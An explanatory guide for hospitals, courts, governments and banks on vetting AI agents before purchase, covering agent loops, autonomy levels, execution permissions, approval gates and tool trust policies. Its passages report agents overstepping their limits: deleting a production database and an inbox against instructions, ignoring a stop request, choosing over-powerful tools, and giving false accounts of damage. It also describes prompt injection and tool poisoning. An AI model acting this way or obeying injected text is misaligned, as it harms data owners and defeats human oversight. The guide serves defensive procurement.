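# Due diligence questions for buying AI agents in hospitals, courts, governments and financial firms

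## What an AI agent is and what its buyer has to find out

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out steps towards a goal, calling other programs along the way, without a person directing each step. Companies sell agents that answer customers, chase invoices, sort applications and update records. The institution that buys an agent (the buyer) remains answerable for what it does. The company that sells it (the vendor) often builds on a model that another company trained and runs. In a hospital, court, government office or bank, the records and payments an agent handles have legal consequences, so the buyer has to find out what the agent can do to them before staff connect it.

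### How an agent works

Suppose a manager types "Schedule a meeting with Marc, Lisa, and Darren next week", an example from the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. The agent's software combines this request with standing instructions and a list of tools in a block of text called the prompt. A tool is any function, connector or outside service that the agent can call to read or change something. Here the tools might be a calendar search, an email reader and a command that sends invitations.

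The software sends the prompt to the model, which returns text that is either a reply to the manager or a request to use a tool, such as looking up Lisa's free hours. If it is a request, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and sends everything back to the model. The next request is for Marc's hours. Darren's calendar is private, so the model returns a request to email him, and then one to check the inbox for his answer. The loop stops when the model returns a message such as "I've booked Tuesday at ten" instead of another request. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, where one user instruction can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

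The model only produces text, and the surrounding software carries out or refuses its requests to change the calendar. This is why a buyer can limit what an agent does. Bolin points out that Codex's main output is often the code it has changed on the user's machine, rather than its closing message. The scheduling agent's main output is the invitations in four people's calendars. Its closing message is the model's account of what happened, so anyone who needs to be sure has to check the calendars.

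A chatbot would have drafted an invitation and left the manager to send it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of thirty prominent agents, says that a chatbot often does harm when somebody acts on what it wrote, while an agent can do harm directly. ChatGPT Agent answers questions and acts on websites from the same chat window, so users may not realise which of their requests will have effects outside it.

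Fixed automation is also more predictable than an agent. A calendar rule that books the first free hour will do so even when that hour falls on a public holiday, and a programmer can work out in advance everything the rule will do. The AI company Anthropic, in *Building effective agents*, distinguishes workflows, in which programmers set the path in code and call the model at fixed points, from agents, in which the model directs its own steps. Customers use the word "agent" for both. Anthropic recommends the simplest system that will do the job, which may mean no agent, and warns that an agent's errors can compound. If each of twenty steps goes right 98% of the time and nothing catches the mistakes, the whole task goes right about 67% of the time. Agents do catch some of their own mistakes, because each tool result gives the model new information, so the real figure depends heavily on the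 task. A buyer who needs the same four steps done the same way every day may still be better off with a workflow, and should at least ask which of the two the vendor is selling.

### Prompt injection

Everything the agent reads, including Darren's email, goes into the same prompt as its instructions. Prompt injection is text placed in such material that the agent follows as an instruction. Suppose the reply from Darren, or from somebody pretending to be Darren, ends with an instruction in white type to forward the manager's calendar for the past month to an outside address. A human assistant would probably never see the line, and would find it odd if they did, but the agent may follow it and forward the calendar.

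*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the system to approve it for interview. SQL injection is an older attack on databases, in which the attacker types a command into a form field meant for, say, a name. Programmers now have a proper remedy for it, because a database treats commands and data as different things and can be forced to keep them apart. A language model predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far, without distinguishing commands from data, and David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

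Developers reduce the risk of prompt injection by training models to rank instructions above quoted material, marking outside text as data, and scanning for attacks. A filter for known phrases is weak because an attacker can always reword the attack. David C tells readers to beware of any product whose maker claims to "stop" prompt injection, a test buyers can use in sales meetings.

The exposure comes from letting an agent both read outside documents and act. An agent that reads outside documents but can only write summaries may write a bad summary. If the same agent can also send email or change records, the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. David C passes on a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing, for as long as it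 is processing that text. The rule is attractive, but a court's agent that reads filings from the public could then do no more than a member of the public can, which would rule out much of the reason for buying it.

In joint guidance published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre, cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to grant them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. Much of the work a hospital or a court would want an agent to do is riskier or more sensitive than that. An institution that uses an agent for such work is accepting a risk these agencies advise against, and needs at least a rough idea of how large that risk is.

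### How much a person is involved

Part of that risk depends on the role the design leaves to people. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as how far an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement, and distinguishes five levels by the user's role. The levels apply to the meeting roughly as follows.

| Level and user's role | Who does the work | What the user can control | The meeting |
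|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and decides; the agent helps on request | Everything | The agent suggests free times; the manager picks one and sends the invitations |
| 2. Collaborator | Both plan and both carry out tasks | The user can edit the plan and take over at any point | The agent gathers free times while the manager writes the agenda and corrects the draft invitation |
| 3. Consultant | The agent leads and asks for knowledge and preferences | The user can pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way to take over | The agent asks whether Lisa's presence matters more than an early date, then books |
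| 4. Approver | The agent works alone until it meets an obstacle or an action that needs sign-off | The user approves, refuses or supplies a missing password | The agent chooses Tuesday at ten and asks for a yes |
| 5. Observer | The agent does everything | The user can read the log and use an emergency off-switch | The manager finds the meeting in the calendar |

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision and does not follow from how capable the model is. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every action. They also distinguish autonomy from the range of things an agent can do. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can run unsupervised, while one with many tools may check in constantly. So a buyer who hears "level 2" knows how closely a person works with the agent, but not how much damage a mistake could do.

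Level 4 may be less safe than it looks. People who approve a long series of requests can stop reading them, and an agent may fail to recognise which of its actions are serious enough to ask about. Feng and colleagues raise both as open problems. They add that if a level 4 agent needs only a single click of approval to take a dangerous action, its risk is similar to that of a level 5 agent, which needs no click.

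*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating agents that organisations build in-house, still uses this five-level scale. The Government of Canada applies a four-level scale to the same meeting example. At its level 3, the system books the meeting itself and notifies the user, which would be level 4 or 5 on the five-level scale. A buyer therefore can't tell much from a vendor's "level 3" unless the vendor says which scale it is using.

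Staff often build a business agent at a lower level than the one at which it later runs. Staufer and colleagues, working from public documentation without testing the products, found that customers typically set the triggers, permitted actions and safeguards by hand on a visual canvas, with the software assisting at level 1 or 2. Once live, these agents often run at levels 3 to 5. A new email or a changed database entry starts them, and nobody takes part while they work. The survey documents this for six products, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and Google Gemini Enterprise. HubSpot's Breeze agents require approval for actions by default, but automatically triggered agents can run in the background without it.

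A sales demonstration in which somebody types requests and reads the replies is therefore poor evidence of how an agent will behave when an incoming message starts it at three in the morning. If incoming mail starts the agent, a stranger can choose when it runs and write part of the text it reads.

### What due diligence is for

Due diligence is the research a buyer does on a supplier and its product before committing to a purchase. *NIST Cybersecurity Supply Chain Management* (Boyens, McWhite and Calloway, 2026), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists five components: foreign ownership or influence, where the product comes from, the supplier's resilience, its basic cyber security practices, and the tiers of suppliers behind it. NIST describes the guide as the minimum reasonable amount of due diligence (NIST, 2026).

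These five checks are useful, but most of them concern the company. A vendor could pass them all and still sell an agent that can overwrite every one of a buyer's records. NIST (2024), in an earlier draft of the guide, described basic due diligence as desk research from public sources. Buyers can't learn from public sources which records an agent can change in a particular hospital, because that depends on the settings of the hospital's own installation.

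Due diligence is one stage in a longer process. The US banking regulators' *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (Federal Reserve, 2023) describes a general process with five stages: planning, due diligence and selection, contract negotiation, ongoing monitoring, and termination. For an agent, planning is the time to ask whether a workflow would be enough. The contract makes the vendor's answers binding, monitoring checks that those answers remain true, and termination has to include withdrawing the agent's access. In September 2026, the regulators proposed replacement guidance that keeps recommended practices for each stage, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). They extended the comment period in November, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party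 risk management guidance* (2026), so the 2023 guidance still applies for now.

Some vendors are too new to have a track record, and others may be unwilling or not permitted to share what the buyer requests. In these cases, the 2023 advice is to document the gap, understand the risk it leaves, and then look for other evidence, add controls or consider a different supplier.

The work needs several departments. Procurement staff run the process and have the most leverage before the contract is signed. Security staff can examine accounts and permissions, and lawyers know which duties the institution cannot hand over. The department that will use the agent is easy to leave out because it often requested the purchase, but it knows things the others don't. The Government of Canada gives the example of an agent meant only to draft replies to service requests. In the ticketing system, certain reply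 actions also mark a request as resolved, so during a busy period the agent starts closing cases, and some clients get incomplete service. A clerk who uses the ticketing system every day might well spot this problem, which a security review could easily miss. The government advises bringing in privacy, security, legal and program staff early, while their objections can still change the design.

An organization that buys an AI agent is still responsible for the agent's work. The Federal Reserve and its fellow regulators write that a bank's use of third parties "does not diminish its responsibility" to operate as soundly and lawfully as if it did the work in-house. The Government of Canada holds a named human owner accountable, even when the agent acts on its own within approved permissions. A contract may require the vendor to pay for some losses, but the bank still answers to its regulator,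 and a government department still answers to the people whose cases it closes.

### Three questions

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies describe a scenario that shows what a buyer has to investigate. An organisation gives an agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts so it can handle purchase approvals and write to suppliers. The organisation reviews those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker then compromises a minor tool connected to the agent and uses it to alter contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look legitimate because the actions carry the agent's trusted identity.

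A buyer could have asked what the agent can do. That depends on its execution permissions, meaning what its credentials and the surrounding software technically allow, regardless of its instructions. In the scenario, these permissions let the agent change contracts and release money.

The buyer could also have asked which tools and texts the agent will act on. The rules that determine this are called a tool trust policy, and this organisation's rules let a low-risk component direct a high-risk one.

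The buyer still has to find out whom the agent acts for. Authority passes through a delegation chain, a sequence of people, agents and services, before an action is taken. An investigator should be able to trace that chain back to someone entitled to give the order. Here the investigator would trace the action in the log to the agent's own account and find nothing to show that an attacker was behind the request.

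## Execution permissions and human approval

The attacker in the purchasing scenario could alter contracts only because the agent had permission to alter them. An agent's execution permissions limit the damage it can do, whether the cause is an attacker, a careless request or a mistake by the model. To find that limit, a buyer has to ask what the agent could do if it ignored all its instructions.

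Suppose a finance office buys an agent to issue refunds. The permission "it can issue refunds" is too vague to check until someone fills in six parts.

| Part | The refund agent | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Issue a refund | "Access to payments" also covers changing bank details |
| Resource | Orders in the online shop | The agent can reach every account the office holds |
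| Identity used | An account that belongs to this agent alone | The log shows a clerk's name |
| Conditions | The customer paid within the past 90 days, and the money returns to the same card | Anyone can receive a refund on any card |
| Limits on amount and rate | $200 each, 30 an hour | One fault can empty the account |
| Expiry | Access ends on 31 March unless somebody renews it | The agent keeps its access after the trial ends |

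*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, breaks down an agent's action in much the same way. It also calls for a record of what prompted the action.

Buyers can easily mistake feature lists, job roles, autonomy levels and prompt instructions for permissions. A feature list covers what the vendor built the agent to do, but the refund agent's account may also be able to change customers' bank details. A clerk's job role may allow access to any of 40,000 customer records, which causes little concern because a clerk opens about fifty a day. An agent with the same role could open them all in a morning. An autonomy level describes how closely a person follows the agent's work, not what the agent is able to do. The model will probably follow a prompt instruction such as "never refund more than $200", but the instruction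 does not block a larger refund.

### Why an instruction is not a limit

An instruction in the prompt changes which requests the model is likely to write, but not whether the surrounding software carries them out.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or were vulnerable to doing so. In 56 of them, the agent had not followed an instruction. Some agents ignored a rule that was still in the prompt. In other cases, the software had removed the rule when it shortened a long session to make room, so even a better model could not have followed it. People are more likely to post about failures than uneventful sessions, so these reports show how agents fail but not how often.

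*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and continued when she told it to stop.

When a vendor says its product has "guardrails", it could mean several things. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents. The ways they enforced rules included a second AI model that reviews each action, ordinary program code, and a user who has to click. Some rules relied only on the agent to follow them. Of these methods, only ordinary code gives the same answer every time. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends placing such limits outside the agent's reasoning, where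 no text the model reads can override them.

Guardrails coded into the agent's own software can also fail, as they did in 147 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, often because a filter checked a command's wording but missed its effect. The $200 limit is therefore safest in the payment system, which can block a $201 refund however the request reaches it.

### Harmless permissions that combine

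An agent that sorts an inbox may read emails from strangers, search old messages and send replies. Each permission seems ordinary, but together they could let a stranger obtain sensitive messages by emailing the agent instructions to find and send them. Some practitioners and the Frontier Model Forum use the term "lethal trifecta" for this combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally.

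Removing any one of the three stops that attack. The buyer could have the agent process mail only from known senders, limit how much of the inbox it can search, or restrict replies to approved addresses. Each option makes the agent less useful, so the buyer has to decide which loss is most acceptable.

The combination can also arise across products. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) examines how the permissions of several agents in an organisation may add up. For example, one agent might copy personnel data into a shared folder while another emails suppliers whatever is in that folder. A buyer who reviews the two agents separately could easily approve both.

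Even a careful list of permissions can miss harmful combinations of actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into its report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The request passes every check on that step because the tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file has a harmless-sounding name.

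To catch this, software must record which data each file came from. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that does this and can block actions. With the monitor, forbidden actions in 120 attacked runs fell from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for another, while each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. Both agents ran on small models, and the monitor had access to everything they did, which may not be possible across a buyer's separate systems.

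### Checking once or checking every time

Software can check an agent's permissions only when a session starts or at every call. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies warn against checking only at the start. In their example, a customer support agent gets broad access at start-up, along with a scheduling component from another company. An attacker compromises the component, and the agent keeps using its saved permissions to reach account functions that should have required a fresh check. The attacker then moves to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

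An agent can exceed its user's current permissions even without an attacker. Suppose a clerk starts a refund agent at nine and loses access to the payment system at noon. If the software checked the clerk's permissions only at nine, the agent can keep using that access until the session ends.

Surapani and colleagues argue for deciding whether to permit each call at the moment it is made, because the exact action, its target and whom it is for are not known until then. The added delay is a weak reason not to do this. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built typically added 24 milliseconds, even though it does more than a simple permission check.

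### Working out the exposure

A buyer can estimate the possible loss by multiplying the limit per action by the number of actions per hour and the hours until someone notices. If the refund agent goes wrong at 6 pm on Friday and nobody notices until staff return at 8 am on Monday, the number of hours is 62.

| Settings | Sum | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| As configured | $200 × 30 × 62 | $372,000 |
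| Limit halved to $100 | $100 × 30 × 62 | $186,000 |
| An alert brings someone within two hours | $200 × 30 × 2 | $12,000 |
| A cap of $2,000 a day on all refunds | $2,000 × 4 calendar days | $8,000 |

The daily cap does best, and it works even if nobody is watching. Its drawback is that some honest customers have to wait until the next day when demand is high. Buyers should ask for a daily cap specifically, because limits on totals are one of the two main gaps that Surapani and colleagues found unsolved in their review. Software that checks each call separately can allow ten $200 refunds to the same person because each refund is permitted on its own. It also matters whether the cap covers all copies of the agent together. If the vendor runs three copies, each with its own cap, the exposure triples.

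An agent with no rate limit can act very fast. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation about Anthropic's Claude Code that works out to 466 files a second. At that rate, the refund agent's 1,860 weekend actions would take four seconds. Payments are slower than file deletions, but probably not slow enough for a buyer to rely on that delay instead of a rate limit.

The time until someone notices a problem is the least certain number in the calculation. Among reports that showed when the user found out, Zhong and colleagues found that 83% of users noticed at once, 10% noticed later and 8% never noticed. The unnoticed cases were mostly silent leaks of passwords and keys. Many of these users were at their own computers, watching. In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in 11% it gave a false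 account. For an agent that works unattended, a buyer should assume that a problem could go unnoticed for the longest holiday weekend of the year, unless the vendor can show an alert that reaches a person.

### Three cases

The allied agencies' guidance describes an agent that has write access across the file systems of the organisation's devices so that it can install security patches. When a malicious insider from outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and "please clean up the firewall logs", the agent does both.

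A feature list would not have mentioned deleting logs, but filling in the six parts would have exposed the problem, because the action is "write anything", the resource is "every file" and no condition covers who is asking. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when it has broad rights and someone without those rights gets it to use them. Restricting write access takes some care because patches need to write to many places, but they don't need to erase firewall logs. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise running agents where they cannot write to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

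In April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. The deletion took a single API call to the hosting company, Railway, and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found a long-lived access token on the user's machine that covered everything in the customer's account, and Railway's API carried out the deletion immediately. A person deleting the same data from Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it.

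Almost every part of that permission was wrong. It covered the whole account, the identity was a token the agent happened to find, and there was no condition, delay or early expiry. The exposure sum doesn't work here either, because the first action destroyed everything, making the rate irrelevant. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) describes what appears to be the same incident, and adds that the agent had explicit instructions not to guess or run destructive commands. An agent's permissions therefore include those of any credential it can find, so a vendor's list of granted permissions may be accurate but omit the most important one.

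The founder, Jeremy Crane, blamed the systems around the model more than the model itself, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. He pointed out that the backups were on the same volume as the live data. Railway later recovered the data and applied the 48-hour delay to deletions by programs as well.

The facts of the Amazon case are in dispute. In December 2025, an Amazon cloud tool that shows customers their costs failed in one region of mainland China. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had caused a 13-hour outage by deleting and recreating a system. Amazon blames misconfigured access controls. It told the newspaper that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, and The Stack quotes it as calling this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". Amazon has since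 made peer review mandatory for production access.

A buyer who fully accepts Amazon's account can still draw the same lesson, because a buyer has to ask about access controls. Amazon also said that Kiro requests authorisation by default, according to Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems*. That may well be true, but it doesn't establish what the engineer's role allowed after someone gave approval.

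### Approval gates

An approval gate is a point at which the agent cannot proceed until a person agrees. Like any other limit, it has to be enforced in software, because an agent that is only instructed to ask may fail to do so. The allied agencies say that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. They suggest sorting actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. The Australian Government's technical standard for agencies that use agents also lists human intervention for irreversible or high-risk actions.

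Some approval gates require a decision on every step and others on a whole plan, and many let the user click "always allow". *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, which is the least informative design. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone.

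Hossain and colleagues tested how well people catch bad requests by giving 80 volunteers twelve requests each, half of which broke a restriction that the user had set. With an ordinary prompt, the volunteers approved 55% of the forbidden requests. Showing the exact details of the action lowered this to 43%, and adding the user's restriction and a full history lowered it to 33%. A screen that arranged the same facts around the consequence ("The attachment was built from raw invoice rows") lowered it to 24%, though chance could explain the drop from 33%. The extra information raised the median decision time from 16 seconds to 39 with the full history and 33 with the consequence screen.

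In Yan's study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the task. The 34 participants who had to approve every action approved 40% of the out-of-task ones, or 32% excluding a phone call to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. Another group could set rules in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the out-of-task actions they were asked about. Letting staff write their own rules may therefore not help much.

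The most worrying result comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the command in one routine approval prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Testers caught it 13.6% of the time overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. An automated check by a second model blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic sells that check, and the testers had little to lose because the project wasn't theirs. But bad requests were rare in this study, as they are in an office, while they made up a third or more of the total in the other two experiments.

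Anthropic also found that its users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are presumably harmless, so the figure alone proves little. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so people seem to pay more attention when there is something worth reading. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), three of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and the other thirteen said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and deadlines rather than trust, so a product that learns new permissions from past clicks may grant permissions that users approved only because they were tired or rushed.

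Across these experiments, people caught between 14% and 76% of the bad requests. None tested officials accountable for the decision, who might do better. A buyer can test its own officials by planting a few bad requests in the queue during a trial.

A weak approval gate is more likely to catch a repeated fault than a single one. If a reviewer catches 14% of bad refunds and each decision is independent, the chance of missing ten in a row is about 22%, and catching one is enough to raise the alarm. The real chance of missing all ten is higher because tired reviewers repeat their mistakes. People most want a gate for actions that do severe damage the first time, such as a deletion that destroys everything, but at the same catch rate the reviewer would miss such an action 86% of the time.

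### The review load

If an office's agent asks for approval 1,000 times a day, reviewing the requests takes about 2.2 hours at eight seconds each, the average in Yan's study. It takes about 4.5 hours at the 16 seconds Hossain's volunteers spent on an ordinary prompt, and about 10.7 hours at the 39 seconds they needed with a full history. Reading the full history each time would therefore occupy one person all day and a second for a few hours. If the office has planned for only one part-time reviewer, that person will click through the requests without reading them closely.

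If only the 50 largest or least reversible actions need approval, the office can spend two minutes on each and finish in 100 minutes. Splitting even those between two people would be sensible, given how badly the testers did after fifty prompts. The other 950 actions depend on limits, automated checks and the ability to undo them. Anthropic similarly recommends automated review for most work and human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

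The Frontier Model Forum is concerned that some approval steps create only an illusion of oversight. An approval step that nobody has time to carry out is probably worse than none, because the institution will rely on it.

### Stopping and undoing

A stop control has to work without the agent's cooperation. Typing "stop" into the chat only gives the model more text to read, and it may not obey, as happened to the researcher whose inbox was disappearing. Withdrawing the agent's credentials works whatever the model does next. The buyer also needs to know what happens to queued actions and half-finished tasks when the agent is stopped.

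Agents act much faster than people. At 466 files a second, someone who takes ten seconds to find the stop button loses 4,660 files. Automatic stops help. The allied agencies suggest rate limits that interrupt long-running tasks, and rules that cut an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Claude Code returns to manual approval after its automated check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session.

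Being able to undo an agent's changes is more useful than an approval gate or a way to stop the agent, because nobody has to act quickly. But undoing them often isn't possible. Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether users recovered their files, 40% were beyond full recovery and another 29% took substantial effort. The researchers built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden damage, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three.

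The undo period has to be longer than the time it takes to notice a mistake. Railway's 48-hour period would have been plenty for PocketOS, whose staff noticed quickly. But if an agent deletes records at 6 pm on Friday, the period ends at 6 pm on Sunday, 14 hours before anyone is back at work. Scarce human attention should go to actions that can't be undone, such as sending a confidential letter, which nobody can recall once the recipient has read it.

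### Is least privilege enough?

Least privilege is the rule that an account should have only the rights its task requires. There is a good case for relying on it and little else, because narrow rights limit the damage whatever the cause, and they work without anyone having to recognise an attack or stay alert through dozens of approval prompts. Railway offered tokens limited to a single environment. If the PocketOS agent had held only a token for its test environment, it could not have deleted the production database.

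The objection to tight limits is that institutions buy agents to do many kinds of work. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) points out that a general-purpose agent handles varied tasks, picks its tools as it goes and works across several systems. Nobody can list in advance exactly which rights it will need, and software that estimates them for each task can grant too few or too many. Tight limits also take upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls running an agent in a closed-off environment safe but high-maintenance, because every new capability needs configuring. Staff who keep getting blocked will ask for broader access, and busy approvers will grant it.

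Much of this objection concerns time, because an agent may need fifty different rights over a year but rarely needs more than a few in any one minute. The software can issue a credential for one task and withdraw it when the task ends, which the allied agencies recommend for high-impact actions. This approach suits recurring work less well, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day, and the Frontier Model Forum still lists it as an open research problem. Letting the model choose its own tools isn't a substitute for limiting its permissions. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six of the agents picked a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases.

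The argument for giving an agent broad permissions is also weaker for a regulated institution than for a programmer. If a finance office is buying an agent to issue refunds and the vendor can't say which permissions that requires, the product may not be ready for that office. Broad permission to read data is often easier to accept than broad permission to change it, as long as the agent has no open channel outside the institution.

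Even so, least privilege is not enough. The refund agent can issue a thousand wrong refunds with narrow rights, and the invoice agent broke its user's restriction with rights it needed for the job. A buyer should start with narrow rights, because they give the most protection for the least effort, then cap totals, such as the number of refunds, and keep human approval for the few irreversible actions.

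### Questions to ask

The vendor's answers should be specific enough to be proven wrong. In a revealing answer, the vendor often admits to a gap, which shows that they have at least looked for one. The figures below are for the refund agent.

| Question | Evasive answer | Revealing answer |
|---|---|---|
| What could the agent's accounts do if it ignored every instruction? | "It only handles refunds." | "Here is the list of its rights. It can also edit customer addresses, because the payment system has no narrower role." |
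| Which limits does ordinary code enforce, and in which system? | "We have enterprise-grade guardrails." | "The payment system refuses anything over $200. The 90-day rule is only in the prompt." |
| What other passwords or tokens could it find where it runs? | "We encrypt all credentials." | "One token, which expires after 15 minutes. Your security team can search the machine." |
| When does the software check its rights? | "Users sign in securely." | "At every call. Remove a user during the trial and watch the next call fail." |
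| Can it read private data, read text from strangers and send things out? | "We block prompt injection." | "Yes, when it handles complaints. It can then write only to the address on file." |
| What is the most it could pay out over a long weekend? | "We monitor around the clock." | "$2,000 a day across all copies, so $10,000 from Friday to Tuesday. The alert goes to your duty officer." |
| Which actions wait for a person, and how often does that person refuse? | "There is always a human in the loop." | "Refunds over $200, about 50 a day. Reviewers refuse 4%, and caught six of the ten bad requests we planted." |
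| What happens when somebody presses stop? | "Administrators can pause it at any time." | "It loses its credentials within five seconds. Payments already at the bank still go through." |
| What can nobody undo, and how long does undo last for the rest? | "We take daily backups." | "Payments and emails. Deleted records stay recoverable for 30 days, including those the agent deletes." |

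## Tool trust policies

A tool trust policy sets which tools an agent may connect to and how far it may act on their descriptions and outputs. If the buyer doesn't write one, the agent by default connects to any tool someone has installed and acts on whatever that tool returns.

Suppose a county buys an agent to process building permits. The agent reads applications, looks up each parcel with a mapping tool that an outside company runs, fills in the zoning field and emails the applicant. The county's IT office vetted and approved the mapping tool, but "vetted" could mean four things.

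| What the county trusts | How it can fail | What the county can check |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher: the company behind the tool | Somebody else uses a similar name, or takes over the company's account | The contract, and the web address the tool runs at |
| The code: the program that looks up the parcel | It has a flaw, or an update copies data elsewhere | A lot if the code runs on county machines, very little if it runs on the publisher's |
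| The description: the text the model reads to learn what the tool does | It contains instructions that have nothing to do with maps | Everything, because anyone can read it |
| The output: the parcel data that comes back | A record contains text that the agent follows as an instruction | Only each result as it arrives |

Any one of these can fail while the other three are fine. The usual supplier checks mostly cover the first row.

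### How an agent finds and calls a tool

Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. Developers download its main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). For the permit agent, it works like this:

1. Somebody adds the mapping tool's server to the agent's settings. A server is the program that offers the tool, and it can run on a county machine or on the publisher's.
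2. The client, which is the part of the agent's software that handles connections, asks the server for a list of its tools. The server returns each tool's name, description and expected inputs.
3. The software adds that text to the prompt, and the usual loop begins. When the model requests a parcel lookup, the client passes the request to the server, which runs its code and returns a result.

The tool's publisher controls the text that arrives in steps 2 and 3, and the model reads both. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) note in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* that a tool's description is free text with no length limit, and that agent frameworks (ready-made software for building agents) pass it to the model word for word.

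Where credentials are held depends on where the server runs. A server on a clerk's computer runs with the clerk's credentials, network access and files (Kraishan, 2026, *Same Name, Different Server*). A remote server usually receives a token from the client and may also hold its own keys, for example to the county's parcel database. Since July 2026, the MCP standard has forbidden clients from reusing one login service's credentials with another. But login is optional in MCP, so a server may require no credentials.

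Anyone can publish a server in the public MCP registry. Tools reach an agent when a user installs them or copies a shared settings file. Some developers offer a directory of vetted outside tools, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that these developers still let users and companies add their own. A county should find out whether every employee who uses the agent, such as a clerk in the permit office, can add tools.

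### What the specification requires

The current specification, published in July 2026, separates what software must do from what it should do. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires servers to check their inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and clean their outputs. The county can't see whether a remote server does any of this. Clients must distrust a tool's annotations, optional labels describing its behaviour, unless they come from a trusted server. The implementer decides which servers count as trusted.

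The MCP specification recommends most of the protections the county would need, but does not require them. Clients "should" let a person refuse a tool call, show what they are about to send, check results before the model reads them and keep a log. The specification does not prescribe any particular way of involving the user. A product can therefore follow MCP without asking before sensitive calls or keeping a log, so a vendor's statement that it supports MCP does not answer a question about safety.

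The specification also allows a server's list of tools to change over time. A server that offers change notices should send one to clients that have asked for them, but a hostile server can fail to send it. The notice also doesn't describe what changed. *ChainWatch* (2026) adds that a definition can change after the user has approved it, with no built-in way for the client to detect the change. The client could save the old text and compare it with the new one. This takes very little code, but a developer has to have added it. The next version of the standard, due on 30 March 2027 according to the Model Context Protocol blog, could improve this.

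### How a tool can mislead an agent

A tool's description may contain an instruction unrelated to the tool's job. Researchers call this tool poisoning. The instruction usually looks like a technical requirement, such as a file the tool supposedly has to read before it can work, so a filter for openly malicious text may miss it.

A tool with a malicious description can influence an agent even if the agent never calls that tool. The security company Trail of Bits found in *Jumping the line* (2025) that the MCP clients it tested followed a malicious description while using other tools. If a clerk adds a free PDF converter to a permit agent, the converter's publisher could influence how the agent uses email.

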